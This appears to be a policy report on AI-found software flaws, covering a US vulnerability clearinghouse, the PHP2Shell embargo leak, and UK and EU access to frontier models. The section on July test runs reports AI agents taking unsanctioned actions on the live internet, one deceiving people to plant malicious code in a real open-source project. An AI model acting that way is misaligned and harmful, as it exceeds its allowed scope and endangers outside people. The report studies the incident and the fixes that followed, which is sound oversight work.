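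Better sorting saves some labour. If Gold Eagle rejects a false report once, a hundred organisations don't each have to examine it. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared findings could especially help local governments and other small operators. The experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the promises were overblown but that help with setting priorities would be useful.

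Moussouris doubts that a central body can set those priorities correctly for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at once. She is right about the final order of work, because only the hospital knows which of its machines keep patients alive. But a clearinghouse can establish facts that are the same for everyone, such as whether an exploit works, and let each organisation decide how to respond.

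### One store of unfixed flaws

A system with details of thousands of unfixed flaws is an attractive target. Moussouris asks, "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" An intruder could copy the exploits that reporters supplied as proof and use them before maintainers fixed the flaws.

CISA's record makes the concern reasonable. Moussouris points out that the agency's keys to Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months. Gold Eagle's administrators were working on secure distribution in July, but they have published little about how they protect the store itself.

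Anthropic, its partners and several private programmes already hold large stocks of unfixed flaws, so the danger would remain even without a clearinghouse. But Gold Eagle adds another copy, possibly the most complete one. The safest design would keep as little as possible in one place. For example, the bank could submit a description of the libpane flaw and hold back the exploit until the maintainers asked for it. This would make automatic validation harder, so the government would have to give up some speed for security.

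### Could the NSA keep a reported flaw secret?

The NSA helped set up Gold Eagle, where its interests in defence and spying could conflict. As part of its defensive work, it joined CISA and foreign partners in July to issue guidance on how organisations should work with outside researchers (NSA (2026)). A company deciding whether to submit a flaw would still want to know which interest the NSA puts first.

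The US government settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The charter applies to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that has one submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. A secretariat run by the NSA passes the recommendation to other agencies. A board then tries to agree, and votes if it can't. Its members include the departments of Homeland Security, the Treasury and Commerce, as well as the Pentagon and the CIA.

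The board considers how many people use the affected product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw would be for intelligence, police work or military operations. It can choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy, such as advising people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. If it keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision every year.

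An ordinary submission to Gold Eagle should not go before this board. The charter exempts flaws that security researchers report for rapid disclosure, and CISA says its disclosure programme still follows its established standards. But the charter is nearly nine years older than the clearinghouse, and the administration does not appear to have explained publicly how the exemption works when the Pentagon helps manage the system that receives the reports.

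The charter would seem to apply to flaws that government staff find themselves, because these are new discoveries by the government. Examples would be an unknown web browser flaw that a model finds while the NSA is reviewing it under the executive order, or a flaw that CISA's team finds with a frontier model. However, the charter makes exceptions where a sensitive operation or an agreement with a partner limits what the government may disclose. A testing agreement with an AI company could contain such a limit, but outsiders can't check because they can't read the August framework.

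The exemption for researchers also leaves a gap. The board will not decide whether to withhold the flaw from the vendor, but an intelligence agency that saw the report could try to use the flaw until the fix came out. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection because it lets agencies use information that companies share under it only for listed purposes, mainly cybersecurity and the response to certain serious threats and crimes. Breaking into a foreign government's network to gather intelligence does not seem to fit that list. Companies still have to trust the agencies to obey the limit, because a secret operation would leave little public evidence.

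AI weakens the argument for keeping flaws secret. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so a foreign intelligence service could soon find much of what the NSA finds with a new model. A secret flaw would then be useful for a shorter time, while American hospitals and banks stayed exposed to it.

AI also strains the procedure. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, according to an unclassified report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A single scan with a frontier model can find more than that, and a board that discusses each flaw separately could not keep up. A better approach would be a standing rule that agencies promptly report AI-found flaws in widely used software to the vendor unless the board makes an exception.

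### A task force without CISA

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump placed under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also been involved since October. Its tasks include coordinating the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators, which is already much of CISA's job. Yet *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project when Trump announced it.

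CISA may have joined the work since then, and it continues to run its part of Gold Eagle. But leaving CISA out at the start was a mistake if the aim was to get companies to report more, because it has handled confidential reports for years. An intelligence chief and a Pentagon official lead the task force, and a foreign-owned software company, or an American one with many foreign customers, may be reluctant to tell them about an unfixed flaw.

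On 12 November members of the task force met to discuss how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, CNA reported. They considered ways for infrastructure operators to reveal vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. In its account of the meeting, the administration described options and progress but announced no decisions.

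### The law that protects companies when they share

Companies' fear of legal consequences is an obstacle for Gold Eagle. A company that reports a weakness in its own network gives the government evidence that customers or regulators might later use against it. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies had little information about what protection they would receive, and might hesitate most to report flaws that had no fix.

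The 2015 information-sharing law provides much of the existing protection. It protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing threat information and monitoring their own networks. It also keeps the shared information confidential, limits how regulators can use it, and lets competitors cooperate on defence without breaking antitrust law. CNA notes that without the law, some defensive monitoring might violate wiretapping rules.

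Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. In February 2026 it extended the law only to the end of September, although the administration wanted a ten-year extension. Congress evidently extended it again, because by 12 November the expiry date had moved to December. As of early December, no long-term renewal is known.

The White House official who introduced Gold Eagle said that without the law the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". That probably overstates the effect on ordinary disclosure. Researchers were reporting flaws to Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre long before 2015. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that the agency has separate legal authority to receive information about vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Someone who finds the libpane flaw could still report it after the law expired.

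The official's warning is more convincing for a bank or a power company that wants to share what it has seen on its own systems. Information shared before the expiry would stay protected, but the company's lawyers would have to find another basis for protecting anything shared later. Wiley Rein suggests that the terms of a contract with Gold Eagle might provide that basis. Negotiating such contracts one company at a time could easily take longer than two weeks, the average time for a serious fix in Anthropic's open-source programme.

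## The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language used by about 70% of websites, by common estimates. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers published fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Security researchers had found the flaws in August with the help of AI models, and those involved kept them secret for ten weeks while the maintainers prepared the fixes. Word of the flaws got out a day before the fixes were published. Several governments told organisations to update immediately or disconnect their servers, and some closed their own websites.

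The two flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, are together nicknamed PHP2Shell. A server sometimes has to abandon a visitor's request partway through, for example when it runs out of memory. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), PHP could then treat half-prepared data as complete, or keep using data in memory it had already freed. An attacker who caused such a failure at the right moment could make the server run commands. Each flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

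The flaws were in PHP itself, so writing a website carefully did not reliably protect it. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) reports that almost every version since PHP 5.4 contains at least one of them. The security firm Calif said it had used the flaws to take over WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three widely used systems for running websites.

### A warning from 2024

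In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months examining PHP's source code for Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The foundation is a nonprofit that pays developers to work on PHP. While fixing the flaws Quarkslab had found, one of the foundation's developers noticed signs of the memory problem behind CVE-2026-109618.

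@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports why the PHP developers say the problem went unfixed for two more years. They dealt with clearer dangers first because nobody had a way to attack this one. Every proposed fix also had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash or forcing add-on makers to change their code. The security team wanted everyone to agree on a solution, and the work stalled. The developers have since called this an organisational failure.

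The original decision matches Jay Gazlay's advice to deal with exploitable flaws first. But AI models then made exploits much easier to build before PHP's developers had agreed on a fix.

PHP's developers were also short of people. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 contractors who mostly work part-time. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team paid for by a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that received money from Anthropic. From July, PHP's developers published 15 CVE entries and handled more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

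### What Calif, OpenAI and Wiz each found

Calif audited PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that lets researchers use the company's models to search open-source software for flaws. The PHP Foundation had asked for the audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The dates below come from the PHP developers' account, as relayed by @IT, and from Calif's and Wiz's timelines, as relayed by OKDIARIO.

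| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 1 August | Ryan Austin of Calif finds several possible ways to attack PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a flaw with the same cause as the problem noticed in 2024, and OpenAI independently reports that cause on the same day |
| 14 August | Calif sends a demonstration attack, which PHP's developers confirm the next day |
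| 19 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, finds its first PHP flaw |
| 21 August | Calif sends a second report |
| 24 August | Wiz reports a different way to attack PHP |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further one |

MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* says OpenAI credited Wiz with finding both flaws independently, while Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with one additional flaw. The dates show that Calif reported the first flaw before Wiz did. Calif probably reported the second flaw first too, if its report of 21 August was about that flaw. Wiz could still have found both flaws independently.

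Accounts differ on which models were used. According to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*, Calif used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for the initial findings but an unreleased OpenAI model to build the exploits. Austin, however, said he had used no special models and no tools that others couldn't get. Both statements can be true if he was talking only about the discovery. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

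Wiz says the models let one researcher do in a week what would have taken a large team months. Wiz's owner makes one of those models, so Wiz has a reason to praise them. Austin gave people more of the credit. He told The Times, in an interview relayed by Fakti.bg's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* (2026), that at first he wasn't sure whether the tool had made a mistake, and that it took a person to understand what it had found.

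### Who knew before the release

PHP's developers made the repair their top priority on 11 August. It required major changes to the core of the language, and the people making them eventually worked around the clock and through weekends. They used Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and reproduce attacks, but people decided what to fix and how.

By October many others knew about the flaws too. PHP's developers had sent the fixes to Linux distributions and to companies that maintain old versions of PHP, so they could have updates ready on the day. Wiz worked with Amazon, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Akamai, Fastly and several other companies on ways to detect attacks and on temporary protection for servers that could not be updated quickly, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). A few operators of critical infrastructure received advice on protecting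 themselves.

OpenAI says it and its partners also involved CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and international partners. It is unclear when each of them learned of the attack. PHP's developers had confirmed the attack on 15 August, but Trump only set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, so it had at most 17 days' notice.

It is also unclear whether Gold Eagle was involved. MeriTalk's account of OpenAI's announcement names CISA but does not mention Gold Eagle. This seems like the kind of case Gold Eagle was created for, since three groups found a flaw in widely used software and many companies needed to prepare. If Gold Eagle did take part, the government has a good reason to say so.

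### How the embargo broke

The first sign of trouble came on 17 October, when somebody tried to use the exploit on a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers. Amazon concluded that the attempt probably came from a real attacker and said it did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw (quoted in Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*).

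The attacker may have learned of the flaw through a leak or found it independently. OpenAI identified the same cause as Calif on the same day, and Wiz found a PHP flaw of its own just over a week later. If several teams with similar tools can find a flaw within a month, a criminal with such a tool might too, and an embargo cannot prevent that.

The public leak began three days later. The times below are in UTC and come mostly from the PHP Foundation's account, as set out in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*.

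| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers appear on forums and social media, with a wrong release time and a wrong severity score |
| 19:30 | PHP announces an urgent release for 14:00 the next day |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| About 23:00 | The advice for critical infrastructure operators may have leaked |
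| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several trial exploits |
| 03:59 | Fastly records the first requests from a tool named after the flaws |
| About 05:00 | Cloudflare switches on filters for its customers |
| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP publishes the fixes |

PHP's developers had planned to publish at 14:00 on 22 October but brought the release forward by exactly a day, as Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports from the foundation's statement. Some reports give the revised date, 21 October, as the planned one.

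One of the first people to post the numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the response. In an apology described in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he wrote that he had wanted to alert other administrators. His contact had told him there was no embargo, and her contact had told her the same. The warning had passed through at least two people before it reached him, and by then it no longer included the instruction to keep it secret.

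Chainguard, by contrast, had received the fix under the embargo and published it more than six hours early. One news report calls this an accident, but Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended it as deliberate. He said he had talked to several other researchers first, told the group immediately, and given the fix to everyone, not only to customers. The PHP Foundation replied that attackers could now study the fix while most users still had no way to install it.

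The foundation's complaint seems justified, although Chainguard did not start the attacks. Fastly saw the most widespread attack tool at 05:11, two and a half hours before Chainguard's release. Calif's video probably did more damage, because it confirmed that the attack worked while everyone was still waiting for the fix.

PHP's developers could arguably have moved faster themselves. In their advance notice they said they might publish early if details came out or attackers began using the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026). Both seem to have happened by the early hours of 21 October, yet they kept to the planned release time of 14:00. They wanted to give distributors time to prepare, and they may not have known what Amazon was seeing. A release at 02:00 would also have come while most European administrators were asleep. It is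 hard to say which choice would have left fewer servers exposed.

### Update or disconnect

On 21 October CISA urged immediate updates, and the NSA advised companies to take a system offline if they couldn't update it at once. Britain's NCSC told organisations to consider doing the same, and the European Union's emergency response team, CERT-EU, recommended isolating affected systems. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked everyone to act that night.

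Many organisations did disconnect their sites. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to a Guardian report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists Dutch government services, London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia among the sites that closed. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website carrying its advice on the flaws. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis closed its large public database of economic statistics.

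Many administrators could not simply install the update themselves. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for the company to do it. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that a volunteer who runs a popular source of PHP packages had no updates ready that day, so users had to switch to another source. People running old versions were the largest group with a problem. Nearly 73% of PHP installations no longer had official support, according to Tom's Hardware.

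PHP's developers published fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but as source code that users had to build themselves. Several reports that these versions got no official fix are therefore only partly right. The source code helps a company with its own programmers, but a small business with a ten-year-old website would probably need to hire someone, or move to a newer version and hope that the site still worked.

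CISA's Directive 26-04 was also poorly suited to the emergency. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a blog post by the security company Hacktron, reports that neither PHP flaw was in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws five days after the release. The catalogue had therefore not yet triggered the three-day rule for the agencies CISA supervises, even though the NSA was telling everyone to update or disconnect.

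### Attacks since the release

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by that evening. These numbers exaggerate the danger because they include people checking for vulnerable servers without breaking into them. By midday on 22 October, Fastly had stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws. About a third were labelled as defensive checks, though an attacker could use the same label.

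Successful attacks took longer to appear. DT Next's *What Is PHP?* reports that the risk-intelligence company Dataminr had found no confirmed break-in by the afternoon of 22 October, and said that attackers were using exploits that did not work. By the middle of November, experts interviewed by ITPro knew of only a handful of break-ins, and some thought the threat had been overblown. The exploit was much harder to get working on a live server than to demonstrate in a laboratory.

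But some of the break-ins were serious. The security company Check Point found that attackers had been using PHP2Shell since 30 October against its own gateways, devices that guard the entrance to a company's network. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the attackers installed hidden ways back in and used tools meant to destroy virtual servers. Other attackers targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers also used PHP2Shell to get into a network affiliated with the US government.

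The owners of those gateways and firewalls may not have known that they were running PHP. A software bill of materials for each product would have listed it.

Estimates of how many servers were at risk differ by a factor of ten or more. Cybernews reported on 19 November that, according to the scanning company Censys, PHP2Shell had exposed over 50 million servers and more than half were still unpatched. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives a range of estimates from roughly two million to more than five million. These figures probably measure different things. External scans are also unreliable, since some servers hide their PHP version, and distributions often repair an old version without changing its number. The security firm Rapid7 told ITPro that such scans had misled people in both directions.

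Even if Censys was somewhat too pessimistic, a very large number of servers were still vulnerable four weeks after governments on three continents told their owners to act. The hospital that took 35 days to install the libpane fix would not have been unusually slow among these owners.

On 19 November PHP's developers released fixes for 18 other flaws. Seven were critical, but these affect only uncommon setups. The security firm Depthfirst had found one of the 18 with AI models tuned for cybersecurity.

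### Could a restricted release have helped?

GPT-5.6 Sol had been on sale to the public for three weeks when Calif began. Keeping GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5 away from attackers would therefore not have stopped them from finding these flaws. A patient attacker with an ordinary account could have used Sol to review PHP's code, although the model's safeguards might have blocked some requests.

Turning the flaws into an attack was harder, and restrictions may have helped here. Calif used an unreleased model for this step. After the fixes came out, Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to another system. Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within hours, but none of the three open-weight models could break into the target remotely. This was a small test by a company that sells security services, but the result is consistent with the small number of break-ins,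 because most attackers would have needed either rare skill or a model whose developer was watching for misuse.

Another reason, Hacktron suggests, is that stolen data is hard to turn into money and the thief risks prison. Restrictions also offer only temporary protection. Based on UK AISI's estimate of the lag, an open-weight model comparable to Sol could appear between November 2026 and February 2027. If half of the affected servers are still unpatched then, many more attackers will be able to use the flaws.

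### How many people to tell

Telling more organisations before publication lets more of them prepare, but any of them might leak the secret. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak among 20 organisations is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Among 200, it is about 87%.

The benefit depends much more on which organisations know early. Cloudflare's filters covered all of its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the fixes came out. A Linux distribution with packages ready can protect everyone who uses it. Telling a bank protects only that bank and its customers, at perhaps the same risk of a leak. It is sensible to give early notice to a few organisations that protect many others, and to tell everyone else as late as possible.

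The PHP response partly followed that rule, and the secret appears to have held for more than two months before leaking several times within a day. The first leak may have helped prompt the others by making silence seem pointless. Akamai, which had taken part in the response, criticised the "scramble" among insiders to be first with the news. It pointed out that the usual rules for sharing such secrets have no legal force and work only because participants want them to.

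A leak can also happen without anyone meaning harm. Calif published its video by mistake, and the consultant thought he was helping. It would have taken almost no effort to mark every message with the date the secrecy ends and to keep exploit videos from anyone who doesn't need them.

### OpenAI's proposed framework

On the day of the release OpenAI proposed a standard procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes five stages:

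1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors, hosting companies and security vendors, hear about it early.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
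5. After publication, the group issues guidance and helps operators install the fix.

Whether an organisation hears early would depend on how many others it protects, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant would get only what its work requires, so a company writing filters might see signs of an attack while another receives a working exploit. The maintainers would make the final decision. If the flaw leaked or attackers began using it, the group would reconsider the date.

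The PHP case supports rules much like these, and applying the same criteria to similar organisations would be fairer than letting an AI company choose privately. But it isn't obvious how the proposal would deal with a participant like Chainguard, which knew the rules and decided that breaking them was right. Maintainers could at least refuse to give early fixes to a company that had published one before. Refusing a large distributor, however, would also hurt its users, so the threat might not be credible.

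The framework also depends on maintainers who can make decisions and have time to carry them out. PHP had known about the underlying problem for two years before Calif contacted it, and a procedure for sharing secrets would not have shortened that delay. The foundation's own reforms address decision-making and staffing more directly. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the security team plans to decide by majority when it can't agree and involve the foundation's management earlier in difficult cases. The foundation has hired more people for security work and is asking companies and public bodies that rely on PHP for long-term funding.

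OpenAI has left several questions open, including how long embargoes should last and how to repair versions that no longer get updates. Another is whether governments or operators that have lost administrative access to systems they own or are authorised to manage should use a flaw to get back in and repair them. For the longer term, OpenAI imagines a service that continuously scans the whole internet and either warns owners or installs the fix itself.

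Such a service could reach the servers that nobody updates, which probably account for most of the remaining PHP risk. However, a faulty automatic repair could shut down thousands of websites at once, and anyone who took control of the service could attack all the machines it was meant to protect. Sending warnings would be a safer start, but it would not help servers whose owners no longer read them.

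## The United Kingdom and the European Union: testing and access from outside

Calif and Wiz used American models to find the PHP flaws, and British and European agencies then had to protect their own websites. Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union has a company that builds models as strong as Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind began in London, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Alphabet owns it and that its best models are American products.

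Britain has built a large testing institute that relies on developers to provide their models. The EU has a law that applies to any developer selling in Europe, but its cybersecurity agency had to wait until September for access to Mythos 5.

### Britain's access by agreement

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. UK AISI reports that it studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, testing their capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, among other things. It also tests safeguards and tells developers about weaknesses so they can fix them. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri,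 2026). The public sees only some of the results, and saw those for both Astra models after release.

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model and can't delay a release if its test results are alarming. CAISI can't do either, but it belongs to a government that can use export controls against the developer.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access to its new Mythos 5.1, according to a UK AISI letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The same month, Politico cited two anonymous sources in reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had tested them. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

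On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute also tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release in November. It is less clear whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not promise access would last, and said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

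*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to stop a dangerous model. The government is considering milder changes to a cybersecurity bill, now in the House of Lords, that would deal with the reporting of serious AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objects that the government's plans contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

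A statute would probably help less than the committee's list suggests. Parliament could require developers to submit any model they want to sell in Britain, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering there. If the US government told a company to withhold a model and the British government told it to hand the model over, the company would probably obey the US government. A statute would be more useful against an uncooperative developer that wants British customers. But it might reduce the goodwill that now leads developers to give UK AISI their models with the filters switched off.

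### How the findings reach operators

UK AISI measures attacks but does not defend networks, so its findings have to reach operators through the NCSC. The two spent five months designing Zero Energy together, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. When UK AISI published the results, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, issued advice alongside them. His main points, according to Infosecurity Magazine, were to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, know who owns each one, disconnect old systems that nobody can patch, and be able to isolate a compromised machine while essential services keep running.

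Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. He also warned that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so banks and power companies have good reason to take the result seriously. These companies get the same public advice as everyone else, and officials may brief some of them privately.

The state can act more directly on flaws found in its own systems, because it can fix them itself. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department, has been trying out frontier models in government cyber defence (UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*). Its staff found and patched over 400 flaws in internal hackathons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan put the total from two pilots at more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

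He also said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If the libpane hospital had been that quick, it would have run the faulty version for about one week instead of five. The figures are the government's own and don't cover private companies.

### The test runs of July

Testing a model's ability to attack can itself cause harm. On 28 July UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July.

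The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cyber challenge with seven models. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual and one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort.

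In the worst case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Libpane's two volunteers could have had to catch an attempt like this without ever having agreed to take part in a government test.

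UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. Evaluators commonly did this, and the institute had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models but did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Staff had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so that success within the rules appeared impossible to the agent. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time.

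UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It informed GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, checking that each task has a permitted solution, and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. The institute ran the Zero Energy tests offline and monitored the models' actions separately.

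Stricter conditions make the tests less realistic. Real attackers can use the internet, so a model tested offline may look weaker than it would be if a criminal used it. This tradeoff seems reasonable, because the offline tests still showed a large advance in Astra's abilities and put no outsiders at risk.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models against any developer that puts one on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report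 serious incidents.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand information (Article 91) | Require technical documents and anything else it needs to check compliance | After stating its purpose and a deadline |
| Test (Article 92) | Evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
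| Restrict (Article 93) | Tell the developer to reduce a risk, limit the model's availability, or withdraw it | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the developer breaks the rules, or refuses information, access or a required measure |

A developer with annual revenue of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.2 billion for refusing to let the Commission test its model.

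None of these powers requires a developer to get the Commission's approval before launching a model in Europe. The Commission would normally investigate once the model is on sale. This is slower than the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which took Fable 5 offline within hours. But it is fairer to the developer, who knows the grounds for a restriction in advance and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

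The Act has two weaknesses as a control on cyber capabilities. Withdrawing a model from the market can't undo the release of open weights. The Act also depends on the model being on the European market, so the Commission probably has little legal power over a model that a company keeps out of Europe. The most tightly restricted models may therefore be the hardest for the EU to examine. The power to test a model for compliance also gives European hospitals and power companies no right to use it for defence.

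### Which European bodies got the models

In April, UK AISI was the only partner outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides still had to negotiate the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would receive in return. The American export order in June complicated the talks. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports.

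| Body | Model | Access | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview | April | Testing by voluntary agreement |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5 | By late July | Testing, with classifiers off |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Before the release in September | Testing, with classifiers off |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5.1 | None in September | Unclear since October |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Confirmed on 10 September | Defensive use only, according to reports in June |
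| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Reported on 10 September | Not public |
| ENISA | Mythos 5.1 | None in September | Unclear since October |

The report of defensive use comes from Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, whose headline appeared about three months before the confirmed access. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that ENISA was also testing Astra, which OpenAI had started releasing only a week earlier. ENISA therefore got Astra much sooner after release than Mythos 5, though it is unclear whether the agency received a version with fewer safeguards.

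The Commission's confirmation came 93 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. If open-weight models trail by four months, about three quarters of the head start had passed by then.

European companies' access is harder to trace because Anthropic did not name most Glasswing members. One company known to have access is the British security firm Sophos, a partner in OpenAI's Daybreak. Since October, European organisations have been able to apply for the tiers of Anthropic's programme that include Mythos 5.1.

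Europe's larger problem is slow repair, which faster access would not have solved. In an ENISA survey, 45% of the providers that manage other organisations' computer systems took more than three months to install critical updates on critical systems (Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026)). Even if ENISA had found a flaw on the first day of a four-month head start and the maker had fixed it at once, those providers' customers would have remained exposed for most of those four months.

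ENISA is also testing how well models from the French company Mistral find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). The results could show whether Europe has a usable alternative if it loses access to the American models.

### The argument for guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allied governments need assured access to strong models but don't need to own them. Citing the June export order, they reason that if the United States cut off an ally again, attackers would still have open-weight models, stolen accounts and ways around safeguards. The ally could therefore lose its best defensive tools while the attacks continued.

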